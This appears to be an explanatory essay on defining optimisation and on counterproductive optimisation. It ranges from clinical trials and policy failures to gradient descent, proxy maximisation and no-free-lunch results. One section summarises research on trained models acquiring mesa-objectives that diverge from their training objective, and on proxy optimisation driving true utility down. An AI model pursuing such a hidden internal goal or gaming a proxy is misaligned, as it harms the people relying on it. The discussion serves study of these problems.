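# Must an optimiser succeed? Counterproductive optimisation and the definition of optimisation

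## What optimising means and why success is in question

In ordinary English, optimising something means making it as good as possible, as when a shop owner optimises her opening hours. Mathematicians use the word more narrowly, for finding the best of a set of available alternatives. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) sets out the usual form. A function f, called the objective, gives a score to each x in a set X of feasible solutions, and the task is to find the x with the best score.

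For many purposes, an objective only needs to rank outcomes from worst to best, without assigning them numbers. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) uses rankings throughout. Numbers become necessary when chance is involved. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) compares two agents, one with even chances of the best and third-best outcomes, the other with a 99% chance of the second best and a 1% chance of the fourth best. A ranking alone cannot settle which agent did better, because it doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are.

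An optimiser is a system that someone describes as optimising for something, such as a person, a company, a computer program or, on some accounts, natural selection. Researchers have not settled what a system must do to deserve that description. *Optimization*, a page by Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents and goals, reports that researchers agree the concept is central but disagree about what it is. *Defining optimization* adds that people in the field tend to feel they know optimisation when they see it.

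Many proposed definitions require an optimiser to achieve something. Dovetail counts something as an optimising system if its states move up a given ranking over time. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) requires a tendency to end up in a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances along the way. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), an optimiser concentrates probability on some of the possible states of the world, given a value function and a number for its optimising power. A common version of the idea, the success requirement, is that a system counts as an optimiser only if it scores unusually highly on its objective. Whether this requirement belongs in the definition is disputed.

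The everyday phrase "making something as good as possible" can describe either an effort or a result. For some other activities, English has separate verbs for the two. A doctor can treat a patient without curing her, and a man can look for his keys without finding them. "Optimise" is not part of such a pair, so if a manager spends a month optimising a hospital rota and the new rota is worse than the old one, it is unclear whether he optimised it badly or failed to optimise it.

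### Goals, means and baselines

*Don't Over-Optimize Things*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces most of the remaining terms through a comic example. Alice, an executive, is late for a meeting in a nearby city and tells her assistant Bob to get her there as fast as possible. A taxi would take about 90 minutes and the train about 100, including the wait. Bob looks for something faster. A helicopter would take 65 minutes, and a driver willing to break the speed limit would take 60. He keeps looking for faster options until he has a private jet taking off from a cleared street and a skydiving instructor who will jump with Alice onto the hotel roof.

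Bob keeps improving by the measure Alice gave him, while his plans get worse by any measure she cares about. Speed was an instrumental goal, something she wanted as a means. A final goal is something wanted for its own sake. In this story we can treat a meeting that goes well as the final goal, although strictly it is a means to something further. Measurable proxies can diverge from the goals they stand for in the same way. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists familiar examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, and GDP for welfare.

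A ranking of outcomes normally gives a outcome no credit for being a useful step towards a better one. Altair's example is a rocket meant to bring rock samples back from another planet. If the criterion is that the samples are safely on Earth, samples in a working rocket before launch rank no higher than samples that have blown up. Giving credit for means requires a separate calculation of what they are likely to lead to. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, allows for such a calculation when he calls a Toyota Corolla an optimised object, although people place little value on the car as an end in itself.

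"Unusually highly" also needs a baseline for comparison, and authors choose different ones. Yudkowsky compares the outcome a system reached with one drawn at random, by dividing the number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached by the number of all possible outcomes. For the second best of eight outcomes this gives 2/8, so a random draw would do at least as well a quarter of the time. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) argues against a family of definitions in which the baseline is how things would go if the system did not exist or did some other random thing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which is what one expects to happen without any action or after some default action.

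Whether an optimiser seems to have succeeded can depend on what its result is compared with. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a fairly good Go player who is thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he starts to play really badly or dies. If the player wins, he has done well compared with a random draw from the possible results, but badly compared with his own absence, because his side would have been more likely to win without him. Nobody would conclude from this that he was optimising to lose.

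What the observer already knows also matters. Altair imagines probes dropped onto a planet covered in thick cloud, where they all roll a long way and end up close together. This is remarkable to someone who expected them to stay where they landed, but not to someone who knows the planet has craters. Altair accepts that there is not always an objective way to choose the baseline, and that the choice depends on what one wants to measure.

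A baseline lets us distinguish falling short from being counterproductive. A firm that aims to raise its profits by 10% and raises them by 2% has fallen short. A firm whose plan leaves profits lower than they would have been if it had done nothing has been counterproductive. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) counts any fall in expected utility (the average score, weighted by probability) below the default as negative optimisation. Counterproductive optimisation is therefore optimising for an objective in a way that leaves it worse than the baseline. This term assumes that optimising doesn't require success, so someone who defines optimisation as successful would call these cases counterproductive attempts at optimisation instead.

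### Four things called "the objective"

It is hard to say whether a system has failed at its objective without specifying which objective. The word can refer to four different things, which people confuse because they often coincide.

The *stated objective* is the one a system, its designer or its spokesman declares. Alice's was "as fast as possible", which poorly described what she wanted, and Bob took it literally.

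The *represented objective* is the one inside the system, which it uses to compare its options. Bob's was travel time. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call this a mesa-objective when the system is a trained model, such as a neural network, that searches through possible outputs or plans and picks those that do well by some internal criterion. Many systems represent no objective. Plants, on their account, carry out routines that evolution has selected and are not trying to achieve anything.

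The *base objective* is the criterion by which a training or selection process picked the system. To a first approximation, evolution picks organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in getting copies of their genes into later generations. Evolution produced human brains, but people use them for their own purposes, including deciding not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues give a smaller example from machine learning. Programmers reward an agent for reaching the door in a maze, and in every training maze the door happens to be red. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things will collect the same rewards. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the first will head for the door and the second for the red objects. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* makes the underlying distinction in general terms. A thing may be good at reaching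 an outcome because predictions about that outcome guide its behaviour, or because something selected its behaviour for reaching it.

A system's *behavioural objective* is the objective an observer would infer from what the system does. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the result of perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers from a system's choices the reward that would make those choices best. Everything has a behavioural objective in this sense, even a bottle cap, though the bottle cap's may be no more than "behave exactly as this bottle cap behaves".

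Mistakes make the behavioural objective diverge from the represented one. A reader who replied to Filan's Go example describes a woman who has spent her whole life in a room with one button. People outside have given her exhaustive evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it regularly, and an observer who knows what the button does and looks only at the results will conclude that she wants paintings destroyed.

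All four can differ in a single case. Suppose a government starts a war and says it aims to free a neighbouring country. Its ministers may privately be weighing something else, such as the next election. The voters may have picked those ministers for their handling of the economy. A historian who looked only at the consequences might infer an aim that nobody had. If the war leaves the neighbour worse off, it was counterproductive for a minister who sincerely wanted to free the country, but it may have succeeded for one who only wanted to be re-elected.

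### The problem

Sincere attempts to optimise can backfire, which is a problem for definitions that require success. In 2021 Chantiel, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, proposed defining an "optimiser" as something that scores unusually highly on some objective function, meaning roughly that very few other things in the world would score as well on the same function. The definition also included a condition about how easily one could redirect the system to other ends. Chantiel then noticed that people sometimes do terribly at what they are optimising for. Someone may start a war to make things better and make them much worse. By the proposed definition, that person is not optimising for a better world, however much thought went into the plan, and might even qualify as an optimiser for some result that nobody intended.

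There are four ways to respond:

- Keep the success requirement, and deny that the person was optimising for a better world.
- Keep it, and say that the person met it at an instrumental goal, such as winning the war, which then failed to serve the final one.
- Require success only under the conditions that the system expected, or under the conditions in which such systems normally operate.
- Drop the requirement, and look elsewhere for what makes something an optimiser.

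Some of the disagreement may be about words. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair says that by optimisation he just means a state going up an ordering, and that defining "trying" would need so much more machinery that it would be a different concept. In his usage, a plan that backfires was never optimisation for its intended end. This usage is consistent, but it leaves "trying" undefined, and some people need a definition of it. Filan, for instance, worried about programmers who train a controller by trial and error without realising that it has come to choose its actions by a criterion of its own. He wanted a test that one could apply to the code before running it, and a definition that depends on how well things turn out is not much use for that.

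### Three systems and one bad policy

An invented case makes it easier to compare the four answers. There are eight policies, and each is certain to lead to a different outcome. The eight outcomes are ranked from worst to best. One policy is to do nothing, which gives the fourth-best outcome, so three policies improve on inaction and four make things worse. Because no chance is involved, we need only the ranking.

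Three systems face this choice, and all three take the policy that leads to the worst outcome.

The *mistaken planner* wants the best outcome. It compares the eight policies and picks this one because it wrongly believes this policy leads to the best result. It is in the same position as the woman with the button.

The *saboteur* wants the worst outcome. It knows exactly what each policy does, and it picks this one because of what it does.

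The *jammed machine* can do nothing else. Its selector has stuck at this one setting, and it compares nothing with anything.

Changing the baseline will not separate them. All three reach the worst of the eight outcomes, four places below the result of doing nothing, so a random draw would be certain to do at least as well. Reversing the ranking does not separate them either, because all three then reach the best outcome. Their behavioural objectives also appear to be the same from this one choice. What they say about themselves is unreliable, since a competent saboteur would claim to want what the planner wants.

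A good definition should still tell them apart, because they need different remedies and will behave differently in future. If someone shows the mistaken planner the true consequences of each policy, it will switch to the best one. The saboteur already knows the consequences and will carry on. The jammed machine needs repair. If someone instead blocks the worst policy, the saboteur will move to the second worst and the machine will stop. The planner will choose whichever of the remaining seven it believes is best, and whether that is better than doing nothing depends on its other mistakes.

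## Policies and treatments that worsened what they were meant to improve

The mistaken planner is invented, but doctors, prison officials and governments have all worsened what they were trying to improve. To show this in a real case, one needs to know what people were aiming for, what they did, and what would have happened if they had done nothing. Crime that rises after a new policy, for example, might have risen anyway. A randomised trial shows what would have happened without the treatment, because chance decides who gets it and the people who don't serve as a comparison. Algorithms can also worsen the scores they compute, but the puzzle about defining optimisation began with human failures like the ones below.

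### Heart drugs

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Many do not feel these beats. By the 1980s several studies had found that patients with more of them were more likely to die. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppress the beats well, and it seemed to follow that suppressing them would save lives. Maloney (1989) points out in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that no data supported treating patients for frequent extra beats this way. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs.

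The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that reduced extra heartbeats (the instrumental goal) also improved survival (the final goal). The investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients to see whether any drug suppressed their extra beats. A drug did so in 1,727 patients, and the investigators randomly assigned only those patients to an active drug or a placebo.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide (7.7%) had died after an average of ten months, against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). Deaths from irregular heart rhythms, together with cardiac arrests that patients survived, numbered 33 in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group. The death rates were similar in the final count, which Journal Watch gives as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators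 stopped this part of the trial and went on testing a third drug, moricizine, but they stopped that early too. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later account of the trial's rationale, they did so because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug, and because there was little chance of showing that it helped anyone live longer.

Researchers could tell that the drugs were killing people only by comparing treated patients with a placebo group. Ordinary practice has no such group, so doctors could easily have missed the harm. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had fewer deaths from irregular rhythms than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, even after researchers adjusted for other differences between the two groups. A doctor who compared these patients would have associated suppression with survival.

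How the drugs did so remains unclear. Maloney mentions that such drugs can themselves disturb the heart's rhythm, turning harmless extra beats into a lethally fast rhythm in the ventricles. The finding also has limits, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended it to kinds of heart disease that the trial didn't study. For patients who had recently had a heart attack, though, the evidence that the treatment was counterproductive is about as strong as such evidence gets.

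### Prison visits

In the 1970s, men serving life sentences in a New Jersey prison began a programme called "Scared Straight". Teenagers who had broken the law, or seemed likely to, visited the prison, and the men tried to frighten them out of crime with aggressive accounts of life inside. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 visitors had stayed out of trouble for three months, and more than 30 other places in the United States copied the programme. The documentary had no comparison group, so viewers couldn't tell how many of the 17 would have stayed out of trouble without the visit.

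*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) collected nine trials with control groups. The trials ran between 1967 and 1992 and included 946 young people. Some programmes were confrontational, while others were closer to lessons or guided tours. In the Michigan trial of 1967, 43% of the boys who toured a reformatory reoffended, compared with 17% of those who didn't.

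The final goal of these programmes was less crime. The instrumental goal was to put young people off it, which is harder to measure, but several evaluators gave the participants attitude tests. Four trials report these together with reoffending rates:

| Trial | Reoffended after a visit | Reoffended without one | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 1979 | 17% | 12% | None on two tests |
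| Texas, 1981 (prison stay without counselling) | 36% | 28% | None on several measures |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 41% | 11% | Worse on one of nine measures, no effect on the rest |
| California, 1983 | 81% | 67% | Better on all eight measures |

The measures of reoffending vary (such as arrests in California and contact with the police in Illinois), and the differences found in Illinois and Texas could be due to chance. In California the programme seems to have reached its instrumental goal, since the teenagers left with better attitudes, but more of them were later arrested. In the other three, it seems to have missed the instrumental goal as well.

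Cochrane's *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, a parallel version of the same review, combines the seven trials with usable figures. It finds that a visit multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36), which would raise a reoffending rate of 50% to about 63%. The New Jersey trial had serious problems with its random assignment, but leaving it out still gives a multiple of 1.47.

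A later analysis, *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2020), found no significant overall effect across 13 studies with 1,536 participants. It included other outcomes related to delinquency as well as offending, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other. It's fairly safe to conclude that these programmes did not prevent crime. They probably caused some, but this is less certain than the harm from the heart drugs.

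Nobody knows why prison-visit programmes like Scared Straight would increase delinquency. Petrosino and colleagues at first suspected that harsh presentations provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent. But the Michigan tour of 1967, which was followed by one of the largest increases, included no presentation.

People's responses to bad results are also evidence of what they were optimising for. After the heart trial, the investigators stopped the drugs, and regulators and manufacturers urged doctors to stop using them for such patients. After the California results, officials ended the evaluation and kept the programme, as Petrosino and colleagues recount. A planner who was mistaken about a policy's consequences would change the policy on learning the truth. Perhaps the officials didn't believe the results. Or perhaps preventing crime was only part of what they wanted, since the visits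 were cheap and gave prisoners a way to do something useful. In that case, the stated objective was not quite the one that guided their choices.

### The sparrow campaign

In 1958 the Chinese government declared sparrows one of "four pests" and mobilised the public to kill them. The final goal was more grain, which sparrows eat. They also eat insects that damage crops, and scientists had warned the government about this. People killed sparrows on an enormous scale, so the campaign achieved its instrumental goal. By 1960 the government had taken sparrows off the list, but the country was already in the worst famine in recorded history.

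In *Campaigning for Extinction*, the economists Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate how suitable each county was for sparrows and compare how harvests changed after the killing. Counties that suited sparrows better had more to lose. For each additional standard deviation of suitability (a standard unit of how much the counties varied), rice output fell by a further 5.3% and wheat output by a further 8.7%. The state also kept taking grain from the counties, which made the losses deadlier. The economists attribute nearly a fifth of the fall in crop output, and about two million deaths, to the campaign.

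These figures assume that, without the campaign, harvests in sparrow-friendly counties would have changed in much the same way as harvests elsewhere. A randomised trial wouldn't need that assumption. The government was reorganising all of Chinese agriculture at the time, so there is more room for error than in the heart trial. The planners' mistake was to count the grain that sparrows eat but not the grain they save by eating insects.

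### False beliefs and substitutes

*Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) offers a useful way to sort such failures. Carissimo and Korecki use the mathematical definition of optimisation, with the alternatives taken from a model of the world. Optimisation can then go wrong because the model is inaccurate, because the objective is a poor one, or because optimising changes the thing the model describes. They also point out that the mathematics still works when the model is inaccurate. A planner who correctly finds the best policy in a model of farming that contains no insects has therefore optimised by their definition, even if the harvest fails.

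The sparrow campaign is a fairly pure case of a false belief about effects. The heart drugs also involved a false belief, but there doctors were using the heartbeat as a substitute for what they cared about. Maloney warns against treating a fall in extra beats as proof that a drug works, when its purpose is to prevent sudden death. People who regularly check a substitute can be reassured each time, as a doctor would have been when she looked at a patient's heart recording and saw the improvement she was hoping for.

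*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) mathematically models what happens when someone maximises such a substitute, or proxy. Neth restates and criticises the model.

In this model, a state of the world is a list of features, each with a numerical value and a lower limit. True utility measures how good the state is and depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some. Each rises when any feature it depends on rises. Every feature uses resources, and the supply of resources is fixed. An optimiser moves through the states that this supply allows, towards one where the proxy is as high as possible.

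Once the optimiser has maximised the proxy, every feature that the proxy leaves out will be at its lower limit. If one of them were still above its limit, the optimiser could reduce it a little without changing the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

Neth gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y. The budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be no more than 20, and neither feature can go below 0. Beauty is hard to measure, so the optimiser maximises happiness alone. This is one path it could take from a state where both features are at 3:

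| | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| All of the budget in use | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Some beauty given up | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| More beauty given up | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first the proxy is a good guide, because unused budget allows happiness to rise without reducing beauty. After that, each gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last. Giving up the final unit of beauty adds only 0.08 to happiness.

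Maximising a proxy doesn't always end this way, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for a condition under which it does. Their condition is that, for any level of true utility, the states within the budget that reach at least that level form a compact set when the lower limits are ignored. Roughly, a compact set has no missing edges and does not extend forever in any direction. Under this condition, nobody can keep trading one feature for another forever while staying within the budget and keeping true utility above a given level.

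They prove that this condition is equivalent to the following result. For any proxy and any level of true utility, however low, there is some neglected feature such that, if its lower limit is low enough, maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to that level or below.

Neth argues that the condition is in one way too weak. The result depends on how far the neglected features can fall, and they may not be able to fall far. If both features in the example start at 2 instead of 3, true utility rises from 4 to 4.25 even though the optimiser neglects beauty completely, because beauty cannot fall below 0.

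Neth argues that the condition is also too strong, because it excludes any true utility function with a floor. If utility can never fall below some level, every feasible state has at least that utility. The set of feasible states is unbounded if we ignore the lower limits, so the condition fails. But a limit on how bad things can get doesn't make proxies safe. Neth compresses the utilities in his example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing their order. Maximising happiness still does the same kind of damage, yet the condition no longer holds.

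He suggests two replacements. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if every one of the best feasible states keeps at least one neglected feature above its lower limit. Someone who maximises the proxy will then miss the best outcome. The second, Actual Balance, is stronger and requires that some neglected feature starts above its limit, and that every feasible state with that feature at its limit is worse than the starting point. Maximising the proxy will then leave things worse than doing nothing would.

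Minimal Balance and Actual Balance correspond to the difference between falling short and being counterproductive. Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, since the best feasible state has happiness and beauty both at about 3.32. Only the start at 3 and 3 satisfies Actual Balance, because no feasible state without beauty scores above 4.25, which is below that start's score of 6 but above the other start's score of 4.

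The model fits some failures better than others. It describes what happens in the long run, when someone pursues a proxy to its maximum, and Neth admits that it leaves out uncertainty and other people's reactions. A university department that counts publications and gradually stops caring about their quality fits the model fairly well. The heart patients are a worse fit, because they were taking ordinary doses and no one was pushing the suppression of extra beats to an extreme. The more natural explanation is that doctors mistook a warning sign for a cause, or at least overlooked the drugs' other effects.

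Neth considers the simple remedy of stopping when true utility starts to fall, but acknowledges that people may not be able to tell when this happens. In the heart trial, detecting the fall took nearly 1,500 patients, half of them on placebo.

### A road that slows everyone down

Other people's reactions can also spoil a plan, sometimes even when no one misjudges their own choices. The best-known example is Braess's paradox, which the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968.

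Suppose 4,000 people drive from one town to another every morning by one of two routes. The northern route begins with a narrow bridge and continues on a motorway. The southern route begins with a motorway and ends with a narrow bridge. Each motorway takes 45 minutes however many cars use it. Crossing either bridge takes one minute for every 100 cars that use it, so the crossing takes 20 minutes with 2,000 cars. When the drivers split evenly, everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and no one can save time by switching.

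Now the city opens a short free road from the end of the northern bridge to the start of the southern one, and we can treat its travel time as zero. The first driver to use it crosses both bridges and arrives in about 40 minutes. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a bridge takes only 40 minutes, which is less than the 45 on the motorway beside it. So every driver takes both bridges, and every journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 40 + 45 = 85.

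It isn't obvious that anyone has optimised badly. Each driver has picked the fastest route available, given what the others are doing. Each trip takes five minutes less than it would if that driver alone went back to an old route, but fifteen minutes more than it did before the road opened. The drivers as a group have done badly, but the group didn't compare any plans, so it's doubtful whether it was optimising for anything.

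The city is a better candidate. If its engineers built the road to shorten journeys, and wrongly assumed that most drivers would stay on their old routes, they were optimising with a false belief. But the road might have opened only because a landowner took down a gate. Journeys would be just as slow, though nobody had been trying to shorten them. So we can't infer from a worse result that anyone was trying to produce a better one.

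### Aims that suffer when people pursue them

Trying to achieve something can get in the way of achieving it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considers theories that tell people what to aim for. He calls such a theory "indirectly self-defeating" if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them end up achieving those aims less well than they otherwise would.

This can happen because people often misjudge what will serve their aims. Parfit is more interested in cases where they judge correctly and still do worse. In one of his examples, a man who always does whatever is best for himself breaks down in a desert at night. He offers a passing stranger a large reward to drive him home. He can't pay until they arrive, and by then paying will bring him no benefit, so he won't do it. Because he is incapable of deceiving anyone, the stranger can see that the promise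 is worthless and leaves him there.

The man would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when doing so is against his interests, but it may be too late to become that sort of person by the time he's in the desert. Better information would help the mistaken planner, but it wouldn't have helped this man. He already knows what each of his actions leads to, and his trouble comes from what the stranger knows about him.

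Parfit doesn't think that such cases refute the theory that gives the aim. If a man wants his life to go as well as possible, that may be a good reason for him to become someone who doesn't always pursue that aim. Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if everyone is worse off by its standards when they all follow it successfully than if none of them did. This happens on the new road, where the drivers all succeed in taking the fastest route open to them and all get home later.

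Trying to fall asleep is a more familiar example of an attempt that defeats itself. Someone who keeps checking whether she is asleep and working out how many hours she has left may keep herself awake. If optimising for sleep requires sleeping unusually well, then trying harder makes her less of an optimiser.

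## Algorithms that worsen the objective they are given

We often have to guess what people in a government or a prison were aiming for, but programmers usually write an algorithm's objective into the code, so anyone can calculate whether the algorithm made it better or worse. Some standard optimisation methods worsen their objective even on very simple problems.

### Gradient descent with too long a step

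Gradient descent is a method for finding the lowest point of a function. It starts somewhere, measures the slope there, moves downhill by the slope multiplied by a fixed number called the step size, then repeats from the new point. Programmers train most neural networks with variants of this method. The function is then the loss, which measures the network's errors, and each step adjusts the network's internal numbers.

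Take f(x) = x²/2, which is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at x = 0. The slope at any point x is just x. So with step size η, each step replaces x with x − ηx, which is (1 − η)x. If the step size is 2.5, each step multiplies x by −1.5, and f by (−1.5)² = 2.25. Starting from x = 1:

| Steps taken | x | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.50 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.53 |
| 3 | −3.38 | 5.70 |
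| 4 | 5.06 | 12.81 |

Every step goes in the downhill direction but overshoots the bottom and lands higher on the other side. The slope is steeper there, so the next step is longer. After ten steps, f is more than 3,000 times its starting value, and it keeps growing without limit.

The method converges on the lowest point if the step size η is between 0 and 2, because each step multiplies x by 1 − η, which is then between −1 and 1. A step size of 1 reaches the bottom in one step. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the bottom but still ends lower than it started. At exactly 2, x jumps back and forth forever between two points of equal height. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that gradient descent on bowls of this kind diverges when the curvature (how fast the slope changes) is greater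 than 2/η. The curvature of x²/2 is 1, so gradient descent on it diverges when η is greater than 2.

Plain gradient descent keeps only the latest point. A program that also kept the best point it had visited could return x = 1 at the end and would lose only time.

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan says he thinks of gradient ascent (the same method, but used to find a maximum) as an optimisation algorithm because he can tell that each iteration improves the objective a bit. In the table above, no iteration improves the objective. Yet the same code with the same step size works very well on the flatter bowl x²/4, where each step multiplies x by −0.25. So to tell whether each iteration will improve the objective, one has to know the objective as well as the code.

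Filan could reply that on any smooth function, a short enough step will improve the objective wherever the slope isn't zero. This is true, and it's a good reason to call the method an optimisation algorithm. But it describes what the method would do with a shorter step than the one the program in the table takes.

Even successful training doesn't improve the objective at every step. Cohen and colleagues trained neural networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step. They found that the sharpness, which is the loss's greatest curvature in any direction at the current point, tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, where η is the step size. If the loss were quadratic, training would diverge once the sharpness exceeded this value.

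Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images with a step size of 0.01, which puts the sharpness threshold at 200. After the sharpness passed 200, the network's parameters began to swing back and forth by increasing amounts, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. It then resumed falling, with many smaller rises along the way. They saw the same pattern across a range of networks and tasks.

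Shorter steps avoided the rises in loss but made training take longer. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps with a step size small enough to keep the loss falling steadily, and 1,000 steps with a larger one. The run that matched Filan's description therefore took longer to reach the objective.

Programmers rarely use full-batch gradient descent. They usually use variants that take a random sample of the data at each step, and what happens in those is less clear. Researchers are also still working out why training doesn't diverge. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) argues that, in a certain mathematical limit, gradient descent behaves like a smooth descent that stays within the region where the sharpness is below 2/η.

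### Looking for the way out of a maze

Shorter steps don't help when the way to a good outcome leads through worse ones. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around your fingers when you pull them apart. To get free, you have to push them together, which at first seems to trap them further.

They tested this problem with simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network controlled each robot, using sensors that showed how far away the walls were and in which direction the goal lay. An evolutionary algorithm bred the networks: it gave every network a score, made slightly altered copies of the ones with the highest scores, and repeated this many times. Lehman and Stanley ran the same algorithm with three kinds of score:

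- In goal search, a network scored more the closer its robot finished to the goal.
- In novelty search, it scored more the further its robot finished from the places where other robots had finished.
- In random selection, it got a random score.

The medium maze had dead ends that led close to the goal. In the hard maze, robots had to go through areas much further from the goal before they could reach it. Lehman and Stanley also removed two walls from the hard maze so that robots could wander outside it. The table gives the number of runs in which at least one robot reached the goal.

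| Maze | Goal search | Novelty search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, goal search always worked but took about three times as many trials as novelty search. In the hard maze, goal search almost always failed, because the robots crowded into dead ends near the goal. Any way out of a dead end led away from the goal at first, and the algorithm gave low scores to robots that took it.

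Whether goal search was counterproductive depends on the baseline. It did far worse than novelty search but about as well as random selection, since a difference between three runs and four could easily be chance. The dead ends where its robots finished were fairly close to the goal in a straight line, so they weren't bad by the measure it used. It is safer to say that goal search fell far short than to call it counterproductive.

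*To know the objective is not (necessarily) to know the objective function* (2018) attributes such failures to confusing the objective, which is to reach the goal, with the function that the algorithm uses to score its attempts. That is part of the problem, but the maze differs from Neth's example of happiness and beauty, in which maximising the proxy ruined the outcome. In the maze, a robot that reaches the goal also has the best possible distance score, so maximising the proxy would have achieved the objective, and the proxy was misleading only during the search for that maximum.

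Novelty search has limits too. When robots could leave the maze, they could reach new places without learning anything about getting through it. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, which was not significantly better than goal search.

The hard maze is an awkward case for a definition of optimisation based only on results. Novelty search used the goal's location only to check whether it could stop, yet it reached the goal in 39 runs. Goal search, which scored every robot by its distance from the goal, reached it in three. Under that definition, novelty search was optimising for reaching the goal and goal search hardly was.

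### The worst possible route

A method can also end up with the worst available option, as the mistaken planner did. In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman has to visit each of several cities once and return home as cheaply as possible. In one popular method, nearest neighbour, the salesman always travels to the unvisited city that is cheapest to reach from where he is.

Suppose the fares between four cities are 1 for A-B and B-C, 2 for A-C and B-D, and 10 for A-D and C-D. A salesman who starts at A and follows the method goes to B for 1 and then to C for 1. He then has to pay 10 to reach D and another 10 to get home, for a total of 22. The only two other round trips, ignoring direction, cost 15 each, so taking the cheapest available ticket at every step gave him the most expensive trip.

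Gutin, Yeo and Zverovich, in *Traveling Salesman Should not be Greedy*, prove that such a set of fares exists for any number of cities. The same is true of the greedy algorithm, another popular method, which keeps adding the cheapest remaining link that could still form part of a round trip. They also report that both methods do acceptably when straight-line distances on a map replace the fares. The fares above could not be such distances, because going from A to D costs 3 through B but 10 directly.

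### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that, if we count every possible objective function equally, any method that beats blind search on some functions does worse on others.

Their theorem assumes that there are finitely many options and finitely many possible scores. A search method examines one option at a time and can use everything it has found so far to choose the next. Examining the same option again doesn't count as a new look. We judge a method only by the scores it finds, not, for example, by how long the computer takes. Under these assumptions, all methods do equally well on average over all objective functions, for any given number of looks.

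A tiny case makes this easier to see. There are three boxes in a row, A, B and C, and each either contains a prize or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. A search may open two boxes. Consider three ways of choosing them:

- Near search opens A. If it finds a prize it opens B, the box next door, and otherwise it opens C.
- Far search does the opposite. It opens C after finding a prize in A, and B after finding nothing.
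- Blind search opens two boxes at random.

The table shows how many prizes each of them finds, with the average for blind search.

| Boxes with prizes | Near search | Far search | Blind search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 |
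| **Total** | **8** | **8** | **8** |

Near search beats blind search in three arrangements and loses to it in three others. They perform equally well overall because the contents of A give no information about the other boxes. Whether A holds a prize or is empty, B holds a prize in two of the four possible arrangements, and so does C. So no rule for choosing the next box does better overall than any other. The reasoning is much the same with more boxes and more possible scores.

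Hill climbing keeps moving to the highest neighbouring point, and hill descending keeps moving to the lowest. Wolpert and Macready point out that, averaged over all objective functions, hill climbing is no better than hill descending at finding high points.

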